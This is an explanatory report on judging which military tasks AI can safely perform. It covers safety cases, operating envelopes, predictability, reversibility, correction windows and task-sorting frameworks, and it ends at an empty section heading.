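# Which military tasks can AI be trusted with? Criteria, tests and limits

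## What it means to guarantee that a military use of AI is safe

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks ranging from answering personnel queries to choosing what a missile will hit. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the directive that binds British defence projects, describes AI as machines that do tasks normally requiring human intelligence, especially machines that learn from data how to do them. Learning from data makes a machine's safety hard to establish. To build a program that recognises tanks, engineers collect labelled pictures instead of writing rules, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its answers match the labels. Nobody can then tell by inspecting the finished program how it will classify a picture unlike those in the collection.

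A safety guarantee is a justified claim that harm stays below a stated limit under stated conditions. It lapses when someone uses the system outside those conditions. Before anyone can test the claim, someone must specify the harm, the limit and the conditions, all of which depend on the system's task.

### The task as the unit of judgment

*A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) sets out the engineering rule that "context-free safety is impossible to argue", since people can misuse almost anything, even a house brick. The UK Ministry of Defence applies this rule to AI. It judges dependability within a given context, which includes the mission, the human involvement and the environment, and it declines to publish a list of acceptable systems. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation far more hostile to military AI, also argues that nobody can evaluate such systems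 effectively in the abstract. Evaluators should therefore judge AI for a specific task, meaning a bounded piece of military work with a stated purpose, setting and consequence.

A hypothetical example shows how much the task matters. An image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to a category, gets 1 picture in 100 wrong. A supply depot uses it to sort 10,000 photographs of spare parts. About 100 parts go to the wrong shelf, and mechanics discover most of these errors when a part does not fit. The dangerous errors are the ones they would not notice this way, such as a bolt of the wrong strength that still fits.

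An intelligence unit now trains the same program to find missile launchers in satellite images, and its error rate is the same. Of 10,000 images, 10 show a launcher. The program flags nearly all of those, but also about 100 of the 9,990 that show none. Roughly ten flags in eleven are false, although the program is still "99 per cent accurate". An analyst can accept that, because dismissing 100 images takes far less time than examining 10,000. A missed launcher is the more serious error, because nobody looks at the unflagged images.

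In the third setting, a weapon fires at whatever the program flags. The same 100 false alarms become 100 strikes on things that are not launchers, even though the code has not changed. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that a system that processes intelligence and one that nominates targets may make the same mistakes and be equally inaccurate, and that one is worse only because of how its output is used. The error rate will probably change too, because a launcher's crew, unlike people storing spare parts, has every reason to cover it, paint it or park a decoy beside it.

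The South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace makes an anti-tank missile, the Cheongeom, whose software can lock on to fixed targets without the operator. The software was trained on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that those frames, played as video, would last between about four and nine hours, and they doubt that this is enough. The calculation is weaker than it looks, since well-chosen stills can differ far more than consecutive video frames. A buyer would need to know which terrain, weather and decoys the frames show, not just how many frames there are.

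Test results for a model alone also cannot guarantee that a military use is safe, because some failures appear only in the full deployed system. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels: the model; the agent, which adds memory, tools and a control loop that lets the model work through many steps; and the deployed system, which adds other agents, the operators and their organisation. In June 2026 the United States Department of War announced a capability of this kind, Agent Network, whose agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. A good score for the underlying model would be little evidence that this use is safe.

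The UK Ministry of Defence holds that compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does, and that developers could probably deliver most concepts safely. This position fits the classifier example less easily. But the ministry also requires more confidence in a system the more people rely on it, so the task still determines how much evidence is needed, even if it does not determine whether the system complies.

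### The range of military tasks

*Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons* (Grand-Clément 2023), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, lists 18 tasks that come before the selection and engagement of a target. They fall under command and control, information management, logistics and training. Several use image recognition, from spotting cracks in propellers to identifying people and vehicles. The list omits medical care, as well as administration and the use of weapons, which Wood and colleagues cover. The examples below come from these two surveys, except those for missile defence and nuclear command.

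| Task | Example of use | What a serious error can do |
|---|---|---|
| Administration | Searching policy documents for the rules that apply | Change a legal term and so lead staff into an unlawful act |
| Logistics | Choosing routes and forecasting resupply | Leave a unit without fuel or ammunition |
| Maintenance | Predicting which part will fail | Let a fault go unnoticed until it causes a crash |
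| Intelligence | Finding vehicles in images, translating intercepted speech | Put a false picture before everyone who decides later |
| Planning | Proposing courses of action, estimating collateral damage | Understate the number of civilians near a target |
| Navigation | Holding an aircraft in position during refuelling | Cause a collision |
| Defence against missiles | Firing at an incoming missile within seconds | Let the missile through, or shoot down a friendly or civilian aircraft |
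| Targeting | Nominating people or buildings for attack, guiding a weapon in its last seconds | Kill people who were not lawful targets |
| Nuclear command | Assessing warnings of attack, advising on a response | Contribute to a nuclear launch on a false alarm |

The tasks in different rows overlap. Palantir's MetaConstellation combines satellite, radar and social media data for intelligence staff, and Wood and colleagues observe that its recommendations and alerts make it likely to contribute to strikes. Grand-Clément expects the earlier tasks to affect the later ones, and she suggests that decision makers may accept AI more readily in the earlier tasks because it is less visible there. A safety claim for an intelligence tool holds only while the tool's output is used for the purposes the claim covers. An uncrewed combat aircraft performs several tasks in one machine. It navigates, manages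 fuel, identifies targets and releases weapons, and each of these tasks needs its own safety claim.

### Safety, legality, effectiveness, and whose safety

The UK Ministry of Defence treats demonstrating safety as separate from legal compliance and good governance. The separation matters because a use of AI can meet one of these standards and fail another. The law of armed conflict permits an attack on a military objective that is expected to kill civilians, provided that the expected harm is not excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, so an attack may be lawful even though it is not safe for the people living nearby. Software that identifies the dead from photographs may injure nobody and still break data protection law.

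Safety is also different from effectiveness. A missile that never arms is safe but ineffective. In some tasks, though, the two are hard to separate, because a ship's crew can die if its missile defence fails to fire. Refusing to use AI for those tasks carries safety risks too, and a fair assessment has to count them.

Military safety engineering developed to protect the people who operate and test equipment. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the British defence ministry's online safety manual for equipment projects, calls for a report before user trials to show that risks to ministry personnel, other people and facilities are under control. The AI Now Institute gives priority to the civilians whom military AI may harm. It cites Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli systems that recommend people and buildings as targets, as evidence that safety failures are already happening.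 Making one group safer can also endanger another. For example, an armoured vehicle that shoots down incoming rockets protects its crew but may endanger the infantry walking beside it.

In a crisis between states, a safety guarantee has to cover the populations of both. Advisory software can work as designed and still help turn a stand-off into a war. Harming lawfully targeted enemy soldiers is a weapon's purpose and not a safety failure, but harm to the same soldiers is a failure if it happens in a war that neither government wanted.

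Someone must also decide how much risk is acceptable. Kelly calls absolute safety unobtainable and asks only whether a system is acceptably safe. British projects must show that risks are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. The AI Now Institute objects that, without legal standards and enforceable thresholds, the organisations that build and field military AI choose their own. One alternative is to compare the new system with the practice it replaces. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers templates for such comparisons when the correct answers are unknown. This approach is attractive for tasks that tired people do badly, but someone must first measure their performance.

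### Three strengths of claim

The strongest guarantee is a mathematical proof. Engineers build a mathematical model of the system and show that, for every input the model allows, a forbidden event cannot happen. They might prove that a drone's flight software never steers it across a boundary, assuming that the position reading is accurate to within ten metres and that the engines respond. The proof covers every flight that meets these assumptions, but it does not cover a flight in which an enemy falsifies the position signal.

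A statistical bound is a weaker guarantee, based on trials. Testers draw cases from the conditions of intended use, count the failures, and state a ceiling on the failure rate with a level of confidence. For example, they might state with 95 per cent confidence that a classifier mislabels fewer than 1 image in 1,000. This means that if testers repeated the whole exercise many times, the ceiling would be too low in at most 5 repetitions out of 100. The bound allows for failures and applies only to cases like those in the sample.

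When neither is available, the guarantee rests on expert judgment. Qualified people study the design, its history and comparable systems, and conclude that the risk is tolerable. There have been too few nuclear crises to sample, for example, so any claim about how a rival government would interpret a sudden manoeuvre rests largely on judgment. Usually no one knows how often such judgments are wrong.

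ASEMS accepts analysis, tests and judgment as evidence, and real claims combine them. Even the proof about the drone depends on somebody's judgment that the assumptions fit the battlefield. Proof is harder still for learned software, because a proof needs a specification. In ordinary software, engineers trace each requirement down to detailed ones and from there to the code. The UK Ministry of Defence notes that with machine learning this tracing often fails at the detailed level. For example, nobody has a formula for what a tank looks like. The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates UK military flying, warned that the resulting risks may be "difficult to quantify" in the safety case for the whole system. It could not yet prescribe a way to resolve them without "architectural mitigation", meaning a surrounding design that contains the AI's failures.

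### The assurance case

However strong the evidence is, it needs a structure that connects it to the claim. Engineers call this structure an assurance case, or a safety case when safety is the only concern. Richard and colleagues divide it into claims about what must be true, evidence that bears on those claims, and an argument for why evidence gathered under test conditions supports a claim about the system in use.

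In a case for the satellite tool, the claim might be that in daylight, over one named district, the tool misses at most 1 military vehicle in 20, and that no flag enters a target file until an analyst has confirmed it. The evidence would be results on images the developers had never seen, and software tests in which the file rejected every unconfirmed flag. The argument would be that the test images match the intended use in sensor, terrain and season, and that the software tests covered the only way a flag can enter the file.

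Now suppose that the testers gathered their images in July and a brigade switches the tool on in January. The claim still sounds reasonable and the test results are still accurate, but the results no longer support the claim because there is now snow on the ground. According to Richard and colleagues, the main weakness of assurance for agentic systems is that the paperwork makes a system look assured when nobody has examined whether the evidence supports the claim.

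Kelly had found the same fault in conventional engineering, where projects produced hundreds of pages of failure analysis but barely explained how it related to the safety objectives. He warned that a project can have a document called the Safety Case without having an actual safety case. His remedy is the Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram that divides each claim into narrower ones until every branch ends in a piece of evidence. In his example of an industrial press, one of the claims is that the press can close unintentionally after its point of no return only if a component fails. The evidence for this claim is a set of tests directed at that hazard and a fault tree, which charts the combinations of failures that could lead to the hazard.

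### Which conditions hold in war

The daylight, district and season in the example are part of the operating envelope, the declared conditions under which a safety claim holds. The UK Ministry of Defence calls this the operational design domain and requires its projects to define it, test across it and at its edges, demonstrate safe behaviour when inputs fall outside it, and monitor the environment during use. A project that buys a civilian robot must also work out what military use adds, above all an adversary who wants the machine to fail.

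Distribution shift occurs when the conditions of use differ from those of training or testing. It also affects routine tasks such as predicting maintenance needs. Wood and colleagues describe how software for this task may learn too little about the worst failures, because a crash can destroy both the aircraft and its data. In a war of attrition, commanders may want only minimal repairs to vehicles they expect to lose soon, a policy that peacetime records do not contain.

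Many safety claims include human involvement as a condition. With a human "in the loop", the system cannot act until someone approves. With a human "on the loop", it acts unless someone stops it. Neither phrase indicates how often the person catches errors. Richard and colleagues therefore do not infer oversight from an operator's presence. An analyst who reliably rejects false flags when reviewing 20 flags an hour may not do so at 200, so the envelope should also specify the pace of work.

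Every guarantee of safety is therefore conditional, so a military task should be judged by which conditions people can state in advance, check at the time and enforce during fighting. A geographic limit does well on all three as long as the position signal is sound. A visibility limit is easy to state and measure. The condition that the enemy uses no new decoys is easy to state, but nobody can check it. A commander short of time can break the rule that analysts treat flags only as leads. Under ASEMS, project teams that proceed with such limits should ask how the people concerned will learn of them, how anyone will enforce them, and whether they create new hazards. The criteria that writers most often propose for sorting tasks are predictability, which affects how exactly anyone can state the conditions, and reversibility, which affects how serious the consequences are if one fails.

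People disagree about what to do while the evidence is missing. The UK Ministry of Defence describes its directive as an aiming point, with many of the supporting tools still in development, and tells projects that fall short to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. The AI Now Institute thinks the lack of evidence supports a moratorium on military uses until rigorous assurance exists. A single answer for all tasks seems hard to defend. The depot can run its parts sorter while it gathers evidence, provided someone checks the critical bolts by hand, because most errors show up when a part does not fit. A weapon that fires on every flag does not allow this kind of learning during use.

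## Predictability and reversibility as criteria

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, and China considers autonomous weapons unacceptable if nobody can terminate them. The criteria behind these positions, predictability and reversibility, apply to any military task. Predictability is how far people can foresee a system's behaviour and its effects in the conditions of use. Reversibility is how far they can detect and undo an error before its harm becomes permanent.

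Scharre (2016) reaches nearly the same pair of criteria in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the think tank Center for a New American Security. He asks how people keep control of a machine they are not steering, and answers that operators must be able to predict how it will behave in its surroundings, including where it will fail, and to correct it when it does. Good prediction lets them avoid using the machine in the wrong place, and correction limits the damage when they predict wrongly.

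### What predictability means

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), starts from the common demand that AI should do what people expect, and for reasons they can understand. This demand combines predictability, which concerns what the system will do, with understandability, which concerns why it does it.

Predictability has a technical and an operational side. Technical predictability is the consistency of the system itself. If engineers show a tank classifier more images like those in its tests, it should make errors at about the same rate. Operational predictability concerns what the system will do in a real place, with weather, traffic and opponents. A patrol robot may follow its route-planning rules correctly, but nobody can say where it will be at noon, because that depends on which roads are blocked.

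Some operational unpredictability is therefore the reason for using an autonomous system at all. Scharre gives the example of a self-driving car, which is hard to build because nobody can list in advance every moment when it must stop or turn. The owner doesn't need such a list, but does need a narrower prediction, for instance that the car will always stop for a pedestrian.

A system can be predictable without being understandable. Software that has forecast engine failures in the same fleet with equal accuracy every year is predictable to a mechanic who doesn't know why it flags a particular engine. A program that picks one of six convoy routes by simulating the roll of a die is easy to understand, but nobody can predict which route it will pick.

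Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, argues that users lose the ability to predict a system's behaviour if they do not understand it sufficiently. The engine software seems to be an exception only while its operating conditions stay the same. Once the fleet moves to a desert, the software's past record is weak evidence of how it will perform, and the mechanic needs to know which measurements it relies on and whether dust affects them. Understanding a system is most useful for predicting its behaviour in untested conditions.

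### Why a reliable system can surprise its users

*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Podar and Colijn, 2025) lists both unpredictability and operational unreliability as risks. The two are easy to confuse. A reliable system has a record of working in known conditions, but to predict its behaviour in other conditions, people also need to know where that record stops applying.

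Complex autonomous systems may behave predictably and safely under most conditions, so Scharre considers it a misunderstanding to call them simply unpredictable. But nobody can confirm how they behave under all conditions, which makes operators less certain which conditions will cause failures.

His clearest example involves conventional software. When eight American F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, their onboard computers shut down and the air force nearly lost the aircraft. Everyone knew where the date line was, but the testers had not discovered how crossing it would affect the software. More test flights over the United States would have improved the aircraft's record without revealing the fault.

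Machine-learning software also makes errors that people find hard to imagine. Scharre describes a study of image classifiers that generally identified objects about as well as people do. When shown patterns that look to a person like static or wavy lines, the classifiers identified them as animals and other objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. A tester who asks what might fool a human observer would not think of such patterns, and the confidence scores would not reveal the error.

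War makes these surprises more likely because it brings distribution shift. Combat can also keep a system from collecting complete and accurate data, according to UNIDIR's announcement of another report by Holland Michel, on data and autonomous systems. Holland Michel concludes that the failures of autonomous systems are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable".

That conclusion is too strong if it means that nobody can foresee anything about a failure. Engineers can expect dust to degrade a camera, and can forbid use in dust storms, even though they cannot say which object the program would mistake for a tank. The conclusion is more convincing for a system that must work across a whole country for months, because nobody can list the conditions to forbid.

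### The correction window

The correction window is the time between a system's error and the moment its harm can no longer be prevented or undone. To correct the error, someone must notice it, decide what to do, and stop the system or cancel its effects. An error is correctable only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < correction window

The same program can make both reversible and irreversible errors in one task. Suppose a depot's software orders the wrong grade of fuel for a brigade, and the lorries leave 48 hours later. A clerk reviews the orders every 24 hours, needs an hour to confirm the mistake, and can cancel within minutes. Correction takes little more than 25 hours at worst, which leaves almost a day to spare. But if the software orders no fuel at all, the clerk sees no wrong entry to question, and the error may go unnoticed until vehicles run out of fuel.

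With a jammed radio link, the problem is the time to stop. A controller who normally watches a drone's pictures and can call it back loses that ability for as long as the jamming lasts, however quickly they would have decided. The outcome then depends on what the drone does alone. Scharre distinguishes between three rules for this situation:

- Fail-safe: the drone attacks only targets that a person has already approved.
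- Fail-dangerous: the drone may also use limited force to defend itself.
- Fail-deadly: the drone may attack new targets that it finds.

Under the fail-deadly rule, nobody can correct a mistaken choice of target until the link returns. The fail-safe rule prevents the drone from choosing new targets, but it can still strike an approved target that civilians have moved next to since the controller last saw it. A drone that returns to base without firing avoids both problems.

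An interceptor launch leaves even less time. Suppose an air defence battery mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile and fires an interceptor that will reach it in 8 seconds. The crew needs 3 seconds to notice, 4 to decide and 2 to destroy the interceptor in flight. That adds up to 9 seconds, so the crew can't save the aircraft and can prevent only the next launch. Requiring approval before each launch would help, but a real missile would keep approaching while the crew decided. Scharre compares this with fast chess, in which a person who has only 30 to 60 seconds per move adds nothing to a computer's play and may introduce errors.

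Nobody can undo a strike after impact, so the decision to strike can be reversed only before the weapon arrives. Scharre recounts a case from NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in which, on 17 April 1999, an American F-15E launched a guided weapon at coordinates where a Serbian mobile radar was supposed to be. The aircraft's weapons officer steered it remotely, using a camera in the weapon's nose. Twelve seconds before impact the picture became clearer, and the crew saw what appeared to be a church steeple. Three seconds before impact the officer steered the weapon into an empty field several hundred metres away. The recording later showed an Orthodox church and no identifiable radar.

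The crew had used about nine of the twelve seconds. They succeeded because the weapon had a camera and a working link, and an empty field was within reach. After release, a crew cannot redirect a bomb that flies to fixed coordinates and has no camera or link.

A stop button shortens the time it takes to stop a system, but not the time it takes to discover what is wrong. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, safety systems and operators reacted within 13 seconds, but nobody yet knew the cause. The control room had about 2,000 alarms. Operators took eight minutes to discover that a valve in the emergency cooling system was closed, and two hours and twenty minutes to discover that a pressure valve was stuck open, and they made some mistakes in the meantime. People supervising a complex military system could lose time in the same way, so an assessor should use realistic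 trials to measure how long they take to detect a fault, and not assume that they notice it immediately.

### How many errors happen before correction

A system that acts quickly can repeat an error many times before anyone notices. The expected number is

wrong actions before correction = actions per hour × error rate × hours to detection

If software performs 20 actions an hour and gets 5 per cent of them wrong, and staff take 6 hours to discover the problem and stop it, the software will have performed 120 actions, of which 6 are wrong on average. At 600 actions an hour and the same error rate, it will have performed 3,600, of which 180 are wrong. To bring the number of errors back to 6, staff would have to discover the problem and stop the software within 12 minutes, or developers would have to reduce the error rate to 1 in 600.

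If the system takes a long time to stop, the calculation should include that time too. The result is only an average. If errors are independent, the slower system will make between 2 and 10 of them in roughly 19 out of 20 such periods, but software errors often are not independent. Suppose that an army repaints its lorries and the software then misreads almost all of them. The 5 per cent error rate from the old tests no longer applies to lorries. The formula's accuracy therefore depends on how well the error rate is predicted for the conditions of use.

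The formula also treats all errors as equal, although 180 misdirected parcels do less harm than 6 mistaken strikes. Scharre accounts for this difference with the concept of damage potential, the damage a failing system could do before a person corrects it. It depends on the hazard of the task and the delay before correction. For weapons, it also depends on how fast they fire, how much ammunition they carry and how far they can travel.

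He illustrates it with four weapons that attack radars. All could use the same seeker, the part that finds the target, so all could misidentify a friendly or civilian object in the same way.

| Weapon | Freedom to search | Wrong targets it could hit |
|---|---|---|
| HARM, a missile fired at a known or likely radar | About four and a half minutes, narrow field of view | One |
| Harpy, a munition that circles and looks for radars | More than two and a half hours, wide area | One, but with more chance of meeting a wrong target |
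| Hypothetical drone that asks for approval of each target | Hours, wide area | Usually one before the controller stops further attacks |
| Hypothetical drone that needs no approval | Hours, wide area | As many as its ammunition allows |

The comparison also shows that the formula needs an upper limit for single-use weapons, because each can make only one mistaken attack. A commander can stop launching more Harpies but may be unable to recall those already in the air.

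Identical machines raise the total further. Copies of a program share their flaws, whereas thousands of people are very unlikely to misjudge a target in the same way. Thirty machines that each perform 20 actions an hour produce the 600 actions in the example above. An enemy who finds a way to deceive one machine may be able to deceive them all. Scharre therefore wants militaries to consider the damage potential of all weapons of one type in use at the same time.

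His argument is about the consequences of failure, and he accepts that autonomous weapons might fail less often than weapons under human control. But even a low failure rate can be too high. If a weapon attacks a friendly unit in 1 out of 10,000 encounters, a campaign with a million encounters would produce about 100 such attacks. A person in the loop cannot prevent all of them but can stop the weapon from repeating the error, as American crews did after their Patriot air defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

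### Combining the two criteria

*Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, considers unpredictability together with the size of the possible harm. It accepts that governments may tolerate different degrees of unpredictability but would prohibit autonomous submarines that can launch nuclear warheads. All military tasks can be judged in a similar way by weighing the AI's predictability against the reversibility of its actions.

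| | Errors usually correctable in time | Errors usually irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour predictable in the conditions of use | Reordering standard spare parts for a depot | Shooting down mortar rounds over a base |
| Behaviour hard to predict | Flagging vehicles in satellite images of an unfamiliar region, for analysts to check | Searching a wide area for radars and attacking them without approval |

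Like the parts sorter, the reordering software can go into use with modest evidence that it is reliable, if staff check samples of its orders. They can also use the wrong orders they find to estimate how often it errs.

Analysts can reject the satellite tool's false flags, but the flags don't help them find the vehicles it misses. The tool therefore belongs in its cell only if analysts continue their ordinary search and use the flags as an addition. If a headquarters removes half the analysts because the tool seems to work, its misses become much harder to correct.

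Shooting down mortar rounds is more predictable because gravity and air resistance largely determine a shell's path, and radar can track it. The American C-RAM system, which defends bases against rockets, artillery and mortars, automatically marks a no-fire sector around each friendly aircraft. An operator verifies each target before the system fires. Since nobody can undo a hit on an aircraft, most of the evidence for such a system must be gathered before it is used, and the limits on firing have to work every time.

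Neither approach works for the radar-hunting drone, because its makers cannot foresee everything it may meet over a wide area in several hours, and its users cannot safely learn from its mistakes. A strong claim that the drone is safe would require much narrower conditions, such as a stretch of sea without civilian or friendly vessels, or a requirement that a person approve each attack.

Such changes move a task within the grid. Testing in the region of intended use can make behaviour more predictable, and a camera and data link can give an operator a few more seconds to correct a strike. The enemy can move the task back by jamming the link or introducing a new decoy, so each placement in the grid needs a date and a list of the conditions it assumes. Both criteria are also matters of degree, and an error that can be corrected may still do serious harm. The grid therefore indicates what evidence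 a task needs, but the harm must still be estimated separately.

### Reversible acts and irreversible replies

An enemy may respond to a reversible act with an irreversible one. A headquarters can switch off a radar jammer in a second, but that does not help if the other side has already mistaken the jamming for the start of an attack and fired its missiles.

Scharre also warns that an autonomous drone patrolling during a crisis might attack a legitimate military target when its own government did not want to start fighting. *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons*, a page on a campaign website, quotes research by the RAND Corporation in which the speed of autonomous systems "did lead to inadvertent escalation in the wargame". A wargame can show that such escalation is possible, though not how often it would happen between real governments.

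Assessors can accommodate this objection by placing a task on the grid according to all its likely effects, including the enemy's reply. The correction window for the jamming then closes when the enemy commits to an attack, even if the jammer could be switched off later. A false warning of attack needs the same treatment. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for the launch of five American missiles. Staff could correct the system's report, but Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to decide on a counterattack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought an American first strike with just five missiles made no sense and reported a malfunction.

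This reply makes the criterion harder to use because assessors have to forecast a rival government's decisions, which they cannot do by testing the software. Jamming or moving troops may be correctable during an exercise but belong in the lower right cell during a crisis, even though the software and the order are the same.

### When doing nothing is irreversible

Inaction is often dangerous in missile defence, because nobody can undo a missile hit on a ship. A rule that confined AI to reversible acts would overlook this danger by treating inaction as the safe choice. According to Scharre, more than 30 countries have defences that can fire under human supervision without waiting for approval, because an attack by many missiles at once could overwhelm human operators.

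An irreversible action can still be justified, but the commander has to compare acting with not acting beforehand. Suppose that 20 rockets approach a base. A crew that approves every shot stops 12 of them, and the automatic mode stops 18. The commander must weigh the 6 extra rockets stopped against the chance of hitting a friendly aircraft. That chance may be negligible when all flights are grounded and unacceptable beside a busy runway, so automatic fire from the same system could be justified in one hour and not in the next.

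Existing defences also have features that limit the harm of a failure. According to Scharre, they protect occupied bases and vehicles, they target objects and vehicles rather than people, and their operators can physically disable them. Remote supervision through software would remove this last protection, since a hacker who took over the weapon might also block the command to stop.

The argument from inaction could justify almost any weapon if commanders applied it to every missed opportunity. An enemy launcher that escapes may do irreversible harm later, but a person usually has time to approve an attack before it drives away. Scharre finds the case for fully autonomous attack weapons unclear, partly because crews in nearby aircraft could approve targets over short-range links that resist jamming. He is even more doubtful about autonomous weapons that target people. Soldiers on foot approach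 more slowly than missiles, so defenders have more time to ask for approval.

### Predictable behaviour and the enemy

If operators can predict a weapon's behaviour, an enemy may be able to as well. If a drone always turns away from jamming, an enemy with several jammers can herd it towards a gun. Scharre calls this behavioural hacking, and it requires no access to the drone's software. *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons* claims that designers make autonomous weapons unpredictable on purpose, to stay ahead of enemy systems.

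*Responsible AI Symposium*, from the Lieber Institute at West Point, defends some unpredictability, using the example of the Hunter 2-S, a group of coordinating drones made by Halcon. Unpredictable movements by individual drones could make the group harder to defend against, and so help it achieve its objective more reliably. The example relies on capabilities the manufacturer advertises, so it is better evidence that this benefit is possible than that the drones deliver it in combat.

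However, the operator and the enemy need to predict different things. Suppose software chooses at random among ten convoy routes, and engineers have checked that every bridge on them can carry the lorries. The commander can rely on the bridges without knowing the route, while the enemy does not know where to lay an ambush. A group of drones could likewise vary its flight paths inside a fixed boundary and attack only approved targets. Safety then depends on predictable limits, within which movements can vary. Testing takes more work, because the engineers have to check ten routes instead of one.

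Randomising a weapon's behaviour cannot hide its fixed limits for long. If a weapon never fires at targets within 200 metres of a hospital, an enemy who watches it may learn to park launchers there. Varying the distance at random would make the rule harder to exploit, but would endanger the hospital whenever the distance was short. A commander who wants to guarantee the hospital's safety has to accept that some launchers will escape.

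## Frameworks that sort tasks by their characteristics

A task's predictability depends largely on what software can learn about it beforehand and how exactly people can specify what they want. Three frameworks use these properties to try to identify which military tasks suit AI. Goldfarb and Lindsay borrow theirs from economics. Researchers at RAND match a task's difficulties to the strengths of particular AI methods. A group at Georgetown University gives commanders questions to ask before they rely on a decision support system, which is software that informs or recommends decisions a person formally makes.

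### Cheap prediction and scarce judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay argue in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that machine learning has made prediction cheaper, and has therefore made the good data and clear judgment that prediction depends on more valuable. They define prediction as filling in missing information, which includes recognising a tank in a photograph as well as forecasting the weather. Judgment means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* illustrates the difference with the example of an umbrella. Software can predict rain, but a person must decide whether the risk of getting wet justifies carrying one.

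*Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), an earlier paper by the same two authors, divides every decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. For a ship's air defence crew, the radar returns are data, and the estimate that an object is a hostile missile is a prediction. Weighing the harm of a hit on the ship against that of shooting down an airliner by mistake is judgment, and the launch is the action. People can hand the whole sequence to a machine only if they can settle the judgment in advance. The authors compare this with medicine, where some diagnoses lead to one clear treatment but others, such as diabetes, need a doctor to weigh each patient's circumstances.

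The framework therefore sorts tasks by whether their data are plentiful and whether people can define the judgment beforehand. The examples in the table are the authors' own.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Defined judgment | Automation advantage: logistics and administration | Automation risk: targeting error |
| Difficult judgment | Human-machine teaming: intelligence and planning | Human advantage: strategy and command |

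"Automation risk" covers machines with a precise goal but poor information. An autonomous weapon ordered to destroy launchers will attack a friendly lorry if it misidentifies the lorry as a launcher. In the teaming category, software helps with prediction, but people must put a lot of effort into guiding and auditing the software. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that military operations will usually involve poor data and difficult judgment. They also expect enemies to make both worse, by corrupting the data or by changing the problem once software has become good at solving it.

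*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) concludes that armed forces are more likely to use AI in their more institutionalised environments. A peacetime depot is a good example because it has fixed part numbers, standard forms and staff who follow the same routine every week.

Even when a task seems to favour automation, the data may be plentiful but unavailable. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) worked out on paper how a decision support system could plan ammunition resupply for American artillery units. As a logistics task, this should favour automation, but they concluded that the main obstacle was access to data, not writing the software. Individual units hold much of the information in slides and in spreadsheets they designed themselves. An assessor who uses the four categories should therefore ask which of the army's data the software will receive.

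### The RAND matching method

Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, developed a more detailed method for the US Air Force. Command and control is the planning and direction of forces. The researchers describe each problem in this field by ten characteristics:

- **Time:** operational tempo, meaning how fast people must plan and act, and the rate at which the environment changes and makes past experience outdated.
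- **Complexity:** the number of possible situations and actions, and reducibility, meaning whether the problem divides into simpler parts.
- **Information:** the availability of data, clutter and noise, the randomness of what actions achieve, the clarity of goals, and the incompleteness of what people know about the situation and the enemy.
- **Importance:** the operational risks and benefits.

The researchers rated each characteristic from 0 to 4, after structured interviews with serving specialists. A high rating always marks a difficulty, so a 4 for data availability means data are very scarce. They rated ten command processes and, for comparison, ten games and test environments that AI researchers commonly use. The median game had 2.5 of the ten difficulties, and the median command process had nine. Success at games is therefore weak evidence that an AI method will work in a headquarters.

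They then rated AI methods from 0 to 4 on eight capabilities. Computational efficiency concerns how much time and memory a method needs, and data efficiency concerns how much training data it needs. A sound method returns only valid solutions, and an optimal method returns the best solution. Robustness is the ability to cope with unexpected conditions, and learning is the ability to improve with experience. Explainability lets an expert understand why the system produced an output, and assuredness lets an expert establish that the system works as intended.

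To connect the two lists, the team invited 50 AI researchers to join an online panel. The members rated how important each capability is for each characteristic, which made 80 pairs, on a scale from 1 to 9. They saw one another's answers, discussed them and could then revise their own. The panel ended with 36 pairs that it considered extremely important. Scarce data, for instance, call for data efficiency. The suitability of a method for a problem is then

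score = sum over the 36 pairs of (rating of the characteristic × rating of the capability)

One worked example is the master air attack plan, which combines many types of air mission. The researchers compared a mixed-integer program, which searches mathematically for the best plan, with a greedy heuristic, which builds a plan by taking the most promising option at each step. Three characteristics of this problem call for computational efficiency, and each has a rating of 2. The heuristic scores 4 for efficiency and earns 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 points, while the optimiser scores 0 and earns none. The heuristic gains another 8 points because it is easier to explain and loses 9 because its plans are worse, which leaves it 23 points ahead, at 199 to 176.

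These scores compare methods for a single task and cannot rank tasks by safety, because the formula gives more points when the task is harder. Calculated from the study's ratings, the same heuristic's score would be 152 for planning the route of a Tomahawk cruise missile and 282 for nuclear retargeting. Dividing each score by the highest one possible for its task gives about 70 per cent for the Tomahawk, 70 for the air attack plan and 68 for nuclear retargeting, so the percentages barely reflect the extra danger of the nuclear task.

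Adding the ratings together also allows a high rating for speed to make up for a missing safeguard. All four learning systems in the study received a 0 for assuredness, whereas the six that do not learn averaged 3.3. The panel considered assuredness essential for seven of the ten characteristics. For a safety decision, setting a minimum for assuredness would make more sense than adding it to the other ratings. The individual ratings are more useful than the total because a buyer can see from them what a method lacks.

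### Scope, data and the people who use the system

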